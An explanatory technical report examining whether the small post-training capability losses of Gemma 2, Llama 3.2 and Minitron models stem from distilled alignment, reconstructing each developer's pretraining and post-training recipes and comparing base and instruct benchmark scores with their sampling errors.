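# Can the low post-training capability cost of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Minitron be credited to alignment distillation?

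## The claim, and the two kinds of distillation behind it

Knowledge distillation trains a small language model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.2 and NVIDIA's Minitron are families of models from 2024 that anyone can download. Their smaller members, with roughly one to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights), learned this way.

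Developers usually release such a model in two versions. The base model continues whatever text it receives. The instruct model is the base model trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. That further training can damage abilities the base model already had, such as mathematics. The capability cost is the base model's score minus the instruct model's score on the same test under the same conditions, and a negative cost is a gain. Older papers call it the alignment tax. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described the worry that "aligned models may be weaker than raw or unaligned models", where "aligned" meant helpful, honest and harmless.

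The small Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Minitron models seem to have lost little capability in post-training. One possible explanation is that they learned their assistant behaviour by copying a teacher that already had it, and that copying disturbs a small model less than learning from human ratings does. But these models had also copied a teacher during pretraining, for a different purpose, and the explanation leaves out any effect of that earlier copying.

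### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) reports training the 2-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens and the 9-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion.

Some developers add mid-training, a shorter stage on selected high-quality text. For example, in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) mid-trained a model on 60 billion tokens after it had been pretrained on 4 trillion. The term has no standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) provisionally defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. Mid-training text often includes questions and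 instructions with their answers, so a base model may have already been trained on some assistant-like material before post-training.

Post-training combines several methods to turn the base model into the instruct model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict good responses to prompts, token by token. The procedure is the same whether people or another model wrote the responses, so if a recipe lists only "SFT", readers can't tell whether it involved any distillation.

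Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing two responses to a prompt and picking the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score that predicts those choices. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The language model then writes responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts it toward higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.

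Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. In rejection sampling, the model generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best ones are used for further fine-tuning. Meta's release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), describes several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO.

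In this report, "direct alignment" means post-training with no teacher to imitate, either on human-written responses or on preference and reward signals applied to the student's own outputs. This differs from the usage in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), where "direct alignment algorithms" are DPO and its relatives. DPO can belong to direct alignment in this report's sense or be part of a distillation recipe, depending on where the preference pairs come from.

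### One token, two targets

Suppose only three words could finish the sentence "She poured the tea into the ...", and the training text continues with "cup". The student currently gives "cup" a probability of 0.5. The student trains on the same sentence in both ordinary next-token training and pretraining logit distillation, but with different targets.

| | cup | mug | river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in next-token training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
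| Target in logit distillation (the teacher's probabilities) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The student's current probabilities | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The first row is a one-hot target, with everything on the word that happened to occur. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave that word:

$$-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$$

How the student divided the other half between "mug" and "river" does not enter into it. Under distillation every word counts, in proportion to the teacher's probability for it:

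$$-(0.6\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.3) \approx 1.02$$

This loss cannot fall below 0.90, its value when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, because the teacher's own predictions are uncertain. The larger number therefore does not mean that the student is doing worse. The remaining 0.12 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Some papers use the full loss and others use only the KL divergence. For a fixed teacher, the two differ by a constant, so the training is the same.

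With both losses, a training step changes the student's raw score for each word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. Next-token training pushes "cup" up by 0.5, "mug" down by 0.2 and "river" down by 0.3. Distillation pushes "cup" and "mug" up by 0.1 each and "river" down by 0.2. So only distillation raises the score of "mug", which is also a reasonable way to end the sentence. Distillation gives the student considerably more information from each of its trillions of training tokens, which is the reason *Gemma 2* gives for adopting the method.

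The raw scores are the logits, hence "logit distillation". A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that teacher logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies NVIDIA's method to a Polish model, writes the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(z_t/T)\,\|\,\sigma(z_s/T)\big)$$

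with $\sigma$ for softmax, $z_t$ and $z_s$ for the teacher's and student's logits, and a temperature $T$ that flattens both distributions when it is above 1. At $T=2$ the teacher's probabilities in the example become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

A developer can also blend the two targets, as He and colleagues do by weighting the next-token loss by $1-\alpha$ and the KL loss by $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary training, and $\alpha=1$ gives pure distillation. The formula in *Gemma 2* contains only the teacher's distribution, and *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), the original Minitron paper, also recommends retraining on the distillation loss alone.

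None of this is alignment in any obvious sense. The text is web pages, code and articles, and the student learns how a larger model would continue them. (If the teacher is itself an instruct model, some of its manner may come across as well, a complication that gets its own section later.)

### Three ways to distil alignment

In alignment distillation, the student copies desired behaviour during post-training. The simplest form is SFT on responses from a teacher. The student trains on the teacher's words but not its probabilities, so each target is one-hot again. If the teacher writes "mug", the target is 0, 1, 0. The average target would approach 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 only over many samples. Gemma 2's developers largely used this method, with responses mostly from a larger model.

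A second form uses the teacher's probabilities on fixed text. The loss is the one from the worked example, and the difference lies in what the teacher has been set up to do. Askell and colleagues wrote a prompt of 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. A model with this prompt in front of it behaves better than one without. They then trained the model to give, without the prompt, the probabilities it had given with it:

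$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large corpus and $p_0$ is the model before this training. They called the method context distillation. Teacher and student were the same network here, but nothing in the formula requires that.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position. The student thus gets corrections on its own mistakes, which might never appear in text the teacher wrote. Work on this method often favours the reverse KL divergence, which weights each word by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. In the tea example, that makes "river" the dominant term, because the student gives it three times the probability the teacher does. *Gemma 2* reports using on-policy distillation as well as training on teacher-written responses.

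Some recipes fall between distilled and direct alignment. *Zephyr* (2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model that first learned from teacher responses and then went through DPO on preferences supplied by an ensemble of teacher models. The second step still depends on teachers, but they supply judgments, which the student can't imitate word for word. It is safer to leave such models out of both groups when comparing the two kinds of alignment.

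### Why a low cost in a small model was notable

In 2022, the best-known evidence indicated that alignment made small models less capable but not large ones. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied RLHF to seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, all with ordinary next-token pretraining. They then compared the models' average accuracy with that of the base models on seven tests of knowledge, commonsense and text completion. The smaller models got worse, suffering what Bai and colleagues call "severe" alignment taxes. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the questions came without worked examples, except on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and scored about the same as before when examples were included. Programming results showed the same split between small and large models. The averages appear only as plotted curves, so there is no exact figure for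 how much accuracy the small models lost.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) added that models lost more of their earlier capabilities as their reward rose. A two-billion-parameter model that keeps nearly all its capabilities through post-training therefore seems to need explaining.

The 2022 result is less clear evidence about directly aligned small models than its fame suggests. Almost all the human comparisons used text from models with 52 billion parameters, so the reward model was scoring small models on writing unlike most of its training data, a caveat Bai and colleagues raise themselves. Their format for multiple-choice questions also tended to lower small models' scores and raise large ones'. Askell and colleagues had already found that adding a long assistant prompt, without any alignment training, made small models worse at programming and large ones better. Some of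 the "tax" may therefore come from small models' difficulty with the format of an assistant conversation.

A bigger problem is in the appendices. Every model that Bai and colleagues put through RLHF, including the smallest, began from context distillation, and the target probabilities came from a prompted model with 52 billion parameters. For the small models, this was alignment distillation from a larger teacher, over 350 million tokens. So the standard example of direct alignment hurting small models combines distilled and direct alignment, and the distillation did not prevent the loss.

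The models are also from an earlier generation. They were pretrained on 400 billion tokens, a fifth of what Gemma 2's smallest model received, and the series has no model between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, the range that includes Minitron's 4B and 8B models and Gemma 2 9B.

### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in full, the claim runs like this:

1. The small Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Minitron models have a low capability cost.
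2. Their alignment was distilled from a teacher.
3. Small models with direct alignment have a higher capability cost.
4. Therefore, distilling the alignment lowered the cost.

Checking Premise 2 depends on what the developers disclosed about each training stage, so the next section reconstructs the recipes. Premise 1 requires base and instruct scores measured under matching conditions, which published tables often lack; the section on measurement addresses this problem. The report tests Premise 3 first by comparing released models and then by examining experiments that align one base model in both ways.

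Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that developers should align the large model before distilling it. They reason that a distilled student gives almost no probability to rare behaviours, and that RLHF and DPO both hold a model close to its starting point, so even strong preference signals cannot bring those behaviours back. In their experiments with the small SmolLM2 models, aligning first produced higher reward and more of the target behaviour. These results measure how well the student acquires the behaviour, but a student could acquire it very well and still get worse at arithmetic. The paper therefore addresses a different question from premise 3, although it seems to support that premise.

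Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also depends on the models with distilled alignment and those with direct alignment being otherwise alike, and they were not. The small models with distilled alignment had also learned from a teacher during pretraining, and those of Llama 3.2 and Minitron had inherited weights from a larger model through pruning. Their abilities may therefore have survived post-training for reasons unrelated to how they were aligned. Separating these possibilities takes experiments that change one stage at a time. Later sections cover such experiments and the design of a cleaner one.

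An experiment by He et al. gives some reason to take the rival explanation seriously. They gave identical post-training, with no further distillation, to students that had been mid-trained with and without a teacher. The students mid-trained without a teacher lost more factual recall, but they had also started with more of it and so had more to lose.

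## What each developer did at each training stage

Premise 2 depends on whose words or probabilities each model imitated in post-training. Google and NVIDIA disclose a fair amount about this, but Meta discloses very little for Llama 3.2. All three describe pretraining in more detail than post-training.

### Gemma 2

Google released Gemma 2 in three sizes. The 2B and 9B models learned by pretraining logit distillation, on 2 trillion and 8 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and science articles. The 27B model learned by ordinary next-token training on 13 trillion tokens. For the two smaller models, *Gemma 2* gives the loss as

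$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{w} t(w\mid c)\,\ln s(w\mid c)$$

with $c$ for the text so far, $w$ for each possible next token, and $t$ and $s$ for the teacher's and student's probabilities. This is the full loss from the tea example.

Google used distillation because longer training improved small models only slowly. The latest ones needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the state of the art by a percentage point or two. Google intended the richer target at each token to "simulate training beyond the number of available tokens". It was already training these models on more than 50 times as many tokens as a standard scaling rule recommends for their size.

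Google does not name the pretraining teacher, but for a smaller test it chose a teacher and student with about the same size ratio as "our target distillation from 27B to 9B". This suggests that the 27B model was the 9B model's teacher. Google makes no similar remark about the 2B model's teacher.

That smaller test is the main evidence in *Gemma 2* that distillation helped. Google trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens twice, once with next-token training and once with a 7B teacher. The model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks without the teacher and 67.7 with it. Google also compared smaller models by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. With the 7B teacher, perplexity fell from 23 to 21 for a model with 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 at 400 million, and from 17 to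 15 at one billion.

The 7.4-point gain is large, but Google doesn't name the three benchmarks or report repeated runs. The two 2B models were trained on the same number of tokens, but the distilled one took more compute because its teacher also had to process all the text.

Google's test changes the pretraining target and keeps the student's size and token count the same, as a causal comparison requires. But Google reports both models only as base models, so the test shows that distillation raises a model's score before post-training but doesn't measure how much of that score post-training then removes. Giving both models the same post-training and comparing their capability costs would have shown what pretraining distillation contributes.

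Gemma 2's post-training started with SFT on English prompts and responses. People wrote some of the responses, but most came from a teacher that Google describes only as "a larger model". Some prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but Google used only the users' questions. Google also filtered the model-written data to remove, among other things, examples of mistaken self-identification, presumably responses in which a model gave the wrong name for itself.

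Google also ran on-policy distillation, but it describes this step in one sentence and doesn't disclose the number of tokens or the form of the loss.

Google then applied RLHF, using a reward model about ten times the size of the model it scored, which would mean roughly 90 billion parameters for Gemma 2 9B. Google trained the reward model on labelled English preference data but doesn't specify who labelled it. Finally, Google averaged the weights of models from several runs of this pipeline with different settings to improve overall performance, so averaging is another possible reason for a low capability cost.

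Gemma 2 is the best case for premise 2 because its post-training included two forms of alignment distillation. It also included RLHF, which counts as direct alignment, so Gemma 2's alignment can fairly be called distilled at the SFT stage but not across the whole recipe. Google describes a single post-training recipe for all three sizes, so the 27B model apparently combined partly distilled alignment with ordinary pretraining.

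### Llama 3.2

Meta made the Llama 3.2 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.1 8B with one pass of structured pruning, which removes whole components of a network. It then trained the smaller models with logits from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets.

According to Meta's model card, *Llama-3.2-1B*, this training used up to 9 trillion tokens, which may be more than Gemma 2 9B received in its entire pretraining. Training took 370,000 GPU hours for the 1B model and 460,000 for the 3B model, and producing the teachers' logits took another 86,000. Meta does not disclose how it combined the two teachers' probabilities or whether it mixed in any next-token loss.

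Meta reports in its release announcement that the rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO that followed also used synthetic data, which it filtered and blended to support skills such as summarization, rewriting and tool use. Meta does not name the model that generated this data. For the larger vision models in the same release, it says it used Llama 3.1 to filter and augment the questions and answers about images.

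Meta's model card describes the safety data as a combination of human-generated data from vendors and synthetic data, but again doesn't name what generated the synthetic data. NVIDIA hosts its own version of the card, which lists both the collection method and the labelling method for Meta's training data as "Unknown".

Meta does describe the recipe as similar to Llama 3.1's, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers that one at length. It had six rounds, which went roughly as follows:

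1. Human annotators compared pairs of responses, usually from two different models, and sometimes edited the better one.
2. Meta trained a reward model on these comparisons.
3. For each prompt, the best available chat model wrote between 10 and 30 responses, and the reward model picked one.
4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected responses, along with synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data.
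5. It then applied DPO, mainly using the newest comparisons.

Models generated most of the resulting training data. Meta made more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for programming alone. In the multilingual SFT data, 2.4% were human annotations, 18.8% were rejection-sampled responses and 34.6% were translated reasoning problems, with the rest adapted from existing language datasets. Even the DPO step involved some imitation, because Meta added an SFT loss on the preferred response with a weight of 0.2.

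Whether any of this counts as alignment distillation depends on which model wrote the responses. The recipe in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is for the 405B model unless Meta notes otherwise. As the largest in its family, that model learned mostly from earlier versions of itself and from specialised relatives such as a programming model. For a 1B model, the same recipe would be direct alignment if the model wrote its own candidate responses and a reward model chose among them, but alignment distillation if Meta reused responses from the 70B or 405B model.

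The second possibility seems likely for at least part of the data. For programming data, Meta reports that the 8B and 70B models improved significantly when trained on data from a larger model, while training the 405B model on its own data did not help and sometimes made it worse. Knowing this, Meta would have had little reason to restrict a 1B model to its own attempts. But this is an inference from how Meta trained other models, and it doesn't show how much of the data came from a teacher. Llama 3.2 is therefore weak support for premise 2, and it would be just as wrong to use it as an example of direct alignment.

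Meta's account also suggests a simpler explanation for a small capability loss, that developers choose recipes that preserve capability. Meta adjusted its data mix in every round of Llama 3.1's post-training to tune performance on a wide range of benchmarks. Google similarly reports that the examples it added to encourage hedging and refusals did not harm Gemma 2's other scores. A developer who checks benchmarks throughout will tend to discard versions that lose a lot of capability, whether or not a teacher model wrote the training responses.

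### Minitron

NVIDIA uses the name Minitron for several models derived from different parent models. The first two, Minitron 8B and Minitron 4B, come from its own Nemotron-4 15B. Later ones come from models that other companies trained.

#### Pruning and retraining

NVIDIA decides what to cut from the large model by running 1,024 text samples through it and measuring how strongly each part responds. It then removes the lowest-ranked parts. For the first Minitron models, it next listed fewer than 20 possible network shapes for each target size, trained each one briefly on 1.8 billion tokens, and chose the best one for full retraining on 94 billion tokens.

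NVIDIA made Minitron in two steps, from 15B to 8B and from 8B to 4B. The original 15B model was still the teacher in the second step, because it produced a better student than the 8B model did. Retraining used only the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities as the loss.

An experiment in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* helps separate the effects of inherited weights and distillation. NVIDIA made a 4B model in four ways, using about the same amount of compute for each. The distilled versions trained on fewer tokens to offset the compute used to run the teacher. HellaSwag tests commonsense by asking for the most plausible continuation of a passage. MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice exam across many subjects, so guessing scores about 25.

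| How NVIDIA made the 4B model | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, next-token training | 150 billion | 46.22 | 24.36 |
| Pruned from 15B, next-token training | 150 billion | 50.85 | 24.57 |
| Pruned from 15B, distillation | 100 billion | 51.04 | 37.81 |
| Pruned from 8B, distillation | 100 billion | 52.04 | 42.45 |

On HellaSwag, inheriting weights accounts for almost all of the improvement, and replacing next-token training with distillation adds only 0.2 points. On MMLU, the pruned model scores no better than guessing until NVIDIA adds distillation, which raises its score by 13 points. The MMLU result may understate what pruning preserved, since a model can retain some of the tested knowledge and still fail at the multiple-choice format. Even so, inherited weights and distillation seem to contribute separately to a small model's abilities. Like Google's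 test, this one covers only base models.

In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues extended the method to models whose original training data NVIDIA did not have. They pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make two versions of Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B. One is narrower than its parent but has the same 32 layers, and the other has the same width but only 16 layers. They also pruned Mistral NeMo 12B to make MN-Minitron-8B.

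These teachers gave poor guidance on NVIDIA's text, possibly because its mix of tokens differed from that of their own training data. Sreenivas and colleagues therefore first trained the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's data at a low learning rate, a step they called teacher correction. This reduced the validation loss (prediction error on text held out from training) by more than 6%. They then trained the students on the distillation loss alone, using 94 billion tokens for the 4B models and 380 billion for the 8B model.

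The text for this retraining came from a dataset NVIDIA had assembled for the final phase of pretraining its Nemotron-4 models. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), that phase includes a small number of "question-answering style alignment examples". Neither Minitron paper specifies whether the Minitron dataset contained them too. If it did, the students had already been trained on question answering before post-training began.

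#### Who wrote the alignment data

The alignment data is harder to trace, and the answer differs between models.

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* describes SFT of Minitron 4B on the instruction data that NVIDIA had used for Nemotron-4 340B. The paper doesn't describe an instruct version of Minitron 8B.

NVIDIA reports in a developer post that it post-trained Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B with its NeMo-Aligner software and the Nemotron-4 340B training data. Sreenivas and colleagues list the steps as SFT on mathematics and code, SFT on instructions, and two rounds of reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). They applied these steps to all their models, including MN-Minitron-8B, but do not name the data.

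The developer post and the paper seem to describe different instruct models. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the narrower Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B scores 52.4 in the post and 79.5 in the paper. The scores for Gemma 2, Phi-2 and Qwen2 are the same in both, so the scoring method probably did not change. NVIDIA most likely aligned its own model again between the two publications. The post therefore identifies the data only for the earlier version, though the later version probably used the same data or an extension of it.

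It is also unclear whether Minitron 4B had any preference training. The original paper mentions only SFT, but Sreenivas and colleagues list what looks like the same instruct model, with an identical score of 6.46 on the conversation test MT-Bench, and write that all their models went through RPO as well.

The origin of the Nemotron-4 340B data is well documented. Models generated more than 98% of it, and human annotators supplied about 20,000 examples. NVIDIA used half of these for SFT and the other half, which were ratings, for reward model training and preference training.

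According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, NVIDIA first generated conversations with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral, and used them to align an unfinished version of its 340B model. That version then generated better data for aligning the next one. A reward model, also with 340 billion parameters, scored the conversations, and NVIDIA discarded those below a threshold. The SFT data consisted of about 800,000 programming examples and 200,000 general ones. The preference data included questions from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, so models trained on it were trained on the kind of problem those benchmarks contain.

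SFT on this data is therefore the simplest form of alignment distillation, but the teachers were different from those in pretraining. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B learned from Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities during pretraining and then from responses by Mixtral and Nemotron models, at least in its earlier version.

#### What RPO adds

RPO is harder to classify. Like DPO, it trains on pairs of responses, a chosen one $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Both methods start from the same quantity:

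$$a=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of that model from before this step, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The value $a$ measures how far training has shifted the model toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The logistic function, $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$, turns $a$ into a probability that the chosen response is better.

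DPO pushes that probability toward 1 for every pair, even if the rejected response was nearly as good. RPO instead takes its target from the reward model. If the reward model scores the chosen response one point higher, and the scaling factor is 1 as in NVIDIA's experiments, the target is $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. A gap of three points gives a target of 0.95. RPO thus differs from DPO much as logit distillation differs from next-token training in the tea example, since both RPO and logit distillation replace an all-or-nothing target with a graded one from another model.

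Sreenivas and colleagues do not disclose where Minitron's preference pairs came from. If NVIDIA reused the 340B model's preference pairs and scores, the small models were learning a much larger model's judgments about responses they hadn't written. This step would then belong in the same intermediate category as Zephyr's preference training, neither clearly distilled nor clearly direct.

RPO could also explain a small loss of capability. NVIDIA developed it after finding that long DPO training often raised one score, such as MT-Bench, while lowering another, such as MMLU. Over three rounds of RPO, the 340B model's MMLU score went from 78.4 to 78.7 and its GSM8K score from 88.5 to 92.3. That model is roughly 80 times the size of Minitron 4B, so the result may not carry over. If it does, some of Minitron's retained capability comes from a gentler form of preference training rather than from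 copying a teacher's responses.

### Disclosures and gaps

None of the three developers published a second instruct model trained from the same small base model with a different kind of alignment. They also didn't publish scores for the small models after SFT but before preference training. Meta did have versions of Llama 3.2 from that point, which it used to build compressed models for phones.

In the table, "inferred" means an entry follows from something the developer wrote about another model or experiment. "None reported" means the developer described the stage without mentioning that step.

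| Stage | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Minitron 4B | Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | MN-Minitron-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited weights | None reported | From Llama 3.1 8B | From Nemotron-4 15B, by way of Minitron 8B | From Llama 3.1 8B | From Mistral NeMo 12B |
| Pretraining teacher | 9B: Gemma 2 27B (inferred); 2B: not disclosed | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Nemotron-4 15B | Llama 3.1 8B after teacher correction | Mistral NeMo 12B after teacher correction |
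| Tokens of logit distillation | 2 trillion and 8 trillion | Up to 9 trillion | 94 billion | 94 billion | 380 billion |
| Next-token loss mixed in | No | Not disclosed | No | No | No |
| Assistant-style text before post-training | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | A small amount (inferred) | A small amount (inferred) | A small amount (inferred) |
| Main source of SFT responses | An unnamed larger model | Not disclosed; partly larger Llama models (inferred) | Mixtral and Nemotron-4 340B versions | Earlier version: Mixtral and Nemotron-4 340B versions; later version: the same (inferred) | Not disclosed; the same (inferred) |
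| On-policy distillation | Yes, amount not disclosed | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Preference training | RLHF | Several rounds of DPO | Accounts conflict: none, or two rounds of RPO | Later version: two rounds of RPO | Two rounds of RPO |
| Source of preference judgments | Labelled data, labellers not disclosed | Not disclosed; human annotators (inferred) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; 340B reward model (inferred) | Not disclosed; 340B reward model (inferred) |
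| Averaging of model weights | Yes | Not disclosed; yes (inferred) | None reported | None reported | None reported |

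## Measuring what post-training cost each model

Premise 1 was that the small Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Minitron models lost little capability in post-training. The developers published only a few pairs of base and instruct scores that use the same questions, prompt and scoring. In most of these pairs the instruct model scores higher, though several of the gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

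### The cost and its sampling error

When both versions answer the same questions, the cost is

$$C = s_{\text{base}} - s_{\text{instruct}} = L - G$$

Here $s$ is a score, $L$ is the share of questions that only the base model gets right, and $G$ is the share that only the instruct model gets right. The cost is therefore a net figure. A model that loses correct answers on 5% of the questions and gains them on another 6% has a cost of −1 point, the same as a model that loses none and gains 1%.

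A test is only a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so every score has a sampling error. For a score $s$, written as a fraction, on $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(s)=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

MMLU has 14,042 questions, which gives a standard error of 0.42 points for a score of 50%, where the error is largest. MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, has only 500, and its standard error is 2.2 points. The cost combines the errors of two scores:

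$$\mathrm{SE}(C)\approx\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(s_{\text{base}})^2+\mathrm{SE}(s_{\text{instruct}})^2}$$

The standard error of a change in score is at most 0.6 points on MMLU and 3.2 on MBPP. A change of more than two standard errors is usually considered unlikely to be due to chance.

The approximation treats the two versions as if they had answered separate sets of questions. In fact they answer the same ones and mostly agree, so the true error is smaller:

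$$\mathrm{SE}(C)=\sqrt{\frac{L+G-(L-G)^2}{n}}$$

If $L$ is 5% and $G$ is 6%, the standard error on MMLU is 0.28 points instead of 0.6. This formula requires results for each question, but the published tables contain only totals, so the standard errors below use the cruder formula and are conservative.

### Gemma 2

Google gives base and instruct scores for all three sizes on two tests.

| Model | Test | Base | Instruct | Cost | Standard error | Size of change in standard errors |
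|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | MMLU | 52.2 | 56.1 | −3.9 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 9B | MMLU | 71.3 | 72.3 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 27B | MMLU | 75.2 | 76.2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2B | MBPP | 30.2 | 36.6 | −6.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 9B | MBPP | 52.4 | 59.2 | −6.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 27B | MBPP | 62.6 | 67.4 | −4.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Every cost is negative, meaning that scores rose after post-training. The 2B model's MMLU gain is far too large to be sampling error, and the MBPP gains of the 2B and 9B models are just over two standard errors. The 1.0-point MMLU gains are borderline and would probably pass with the exact formula. Taken alone, the 27B model's MBPP gain could be chance, but all six scores rose.

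These scores show no sign of loss at any size, but they cover only two abilities and come from the developer, which chose its recipe partly by benchmark results. According to *Gemma 2*, both tests are few-shot, meaning the prompt contains worked examples. Google doesn't specify whether the instruct models received the questions in their usual chat format.

### Llama 3.2

Meta's model card has separate tables for base and instruct models, and two tests appear in both. The gains look enormous.

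| | Base 1B | Instruct 1B | Base 3B | Instruct 3B | Examples in the base prompt | Examples in the instruct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.2 | 49.3 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 5 | 5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.8 | 59.4 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 25 | 0 |

Sampling error can't explain a 17-point gain on MMLU, but a difference in scoring might. The Llama 3.2 card labels the base metric "acc_char" and the instruct metric "acc". Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details*, written for Llama 3.1, describes how Meta took the most probable answer letter for base models but asked instruct models to write the letter. The labels suggest that Meta did the same for Llama 3.2.

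This split is common. The RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes probability scoring as standard for base models, which couldn't always answer in a clean format, and written answers as standard after post-training since about 2024. Probability scoring makes sense for ranking base models against each other, but the difference between a model's base and post-trained scores then reflects both a change in the model and a change in the test.

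The averages may also differ. A macro average weights MMLU's 57 subjects equally, while a micro average weights every question equally. Meta's card labels both columns as macro averages and lists 69.4 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the evaluation notes give 69.44 as that model's micro average. The instruct column may therefore be mislabeled, or the model's two averages may be close. The Llama 3.1 8B base model's averages are 66.7 and 65.6, so comparing a macro average with a micro average could shift the measured cost by about a point.

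Meta used nearly the same procedure to test the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question. Both versions saw five examples and reasoned in writing before answering, though the instruct model could write twice as much. The base model scored 35.6 and the instruct model scored 47.0, so the parent model's gain doesn't depend on switching from scoring probabilities to scoring written answers. For the 1B and 3B models, the model card's MMLU and ARC figures can't be used to calculate a capability cost as defined here.

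### Minitron

Sreenivas and colleagues tested both versions of four Minitron models on MMLU with five examples. "Width" is the narrower Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, and "Depth" is the one with half the layers.

| Model | Base | Instruct | Cost | Size of change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 4B | 58.6 | 59.3 | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth | 58.7 | 61.2 | −2.5 | 4.3 |
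| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Width | 60.5 | 59.9 | +0.6 | 1.0 |
| MN-Minitron-8B | 69.5 | 70.4 | −0.9 | 1.6 |

Only the Depth model's gain clearly exceeds sampling error. The Width model's score is the only one of the developers' matched scores that fell after post-training, and the drop is well within the error. MMLU performance seems to have hardly changed in three of the four models.

Their mathematics and programming scores rose far more. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Minitron 4B went from 24.1 to 65.1, the Depth model from 16.8 to 71.1, the Width model from 41.2 to 79.8, and MN-Minitron-8B from 58.5 to 87.1. The prompts included five worked examples for the base models and none for the instruct models. On MBPP, a programming test, all four models gained between 28 and 33 points. The MBPP prompts included no examples for either version, but NVIDIA sampled the base models'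 programs with some randomness and always used the most likely token for the instruct models.

Those differences in method are unlikely to account for gains this large. The models had just gone through supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and code, so they had probably learned new skills or learned to use ones they already had. This makes the cost hard to interpret, because a model could forget a good deal of arithmetic in one part of post-training, relearn it in another, and still finish with a large negative cost.

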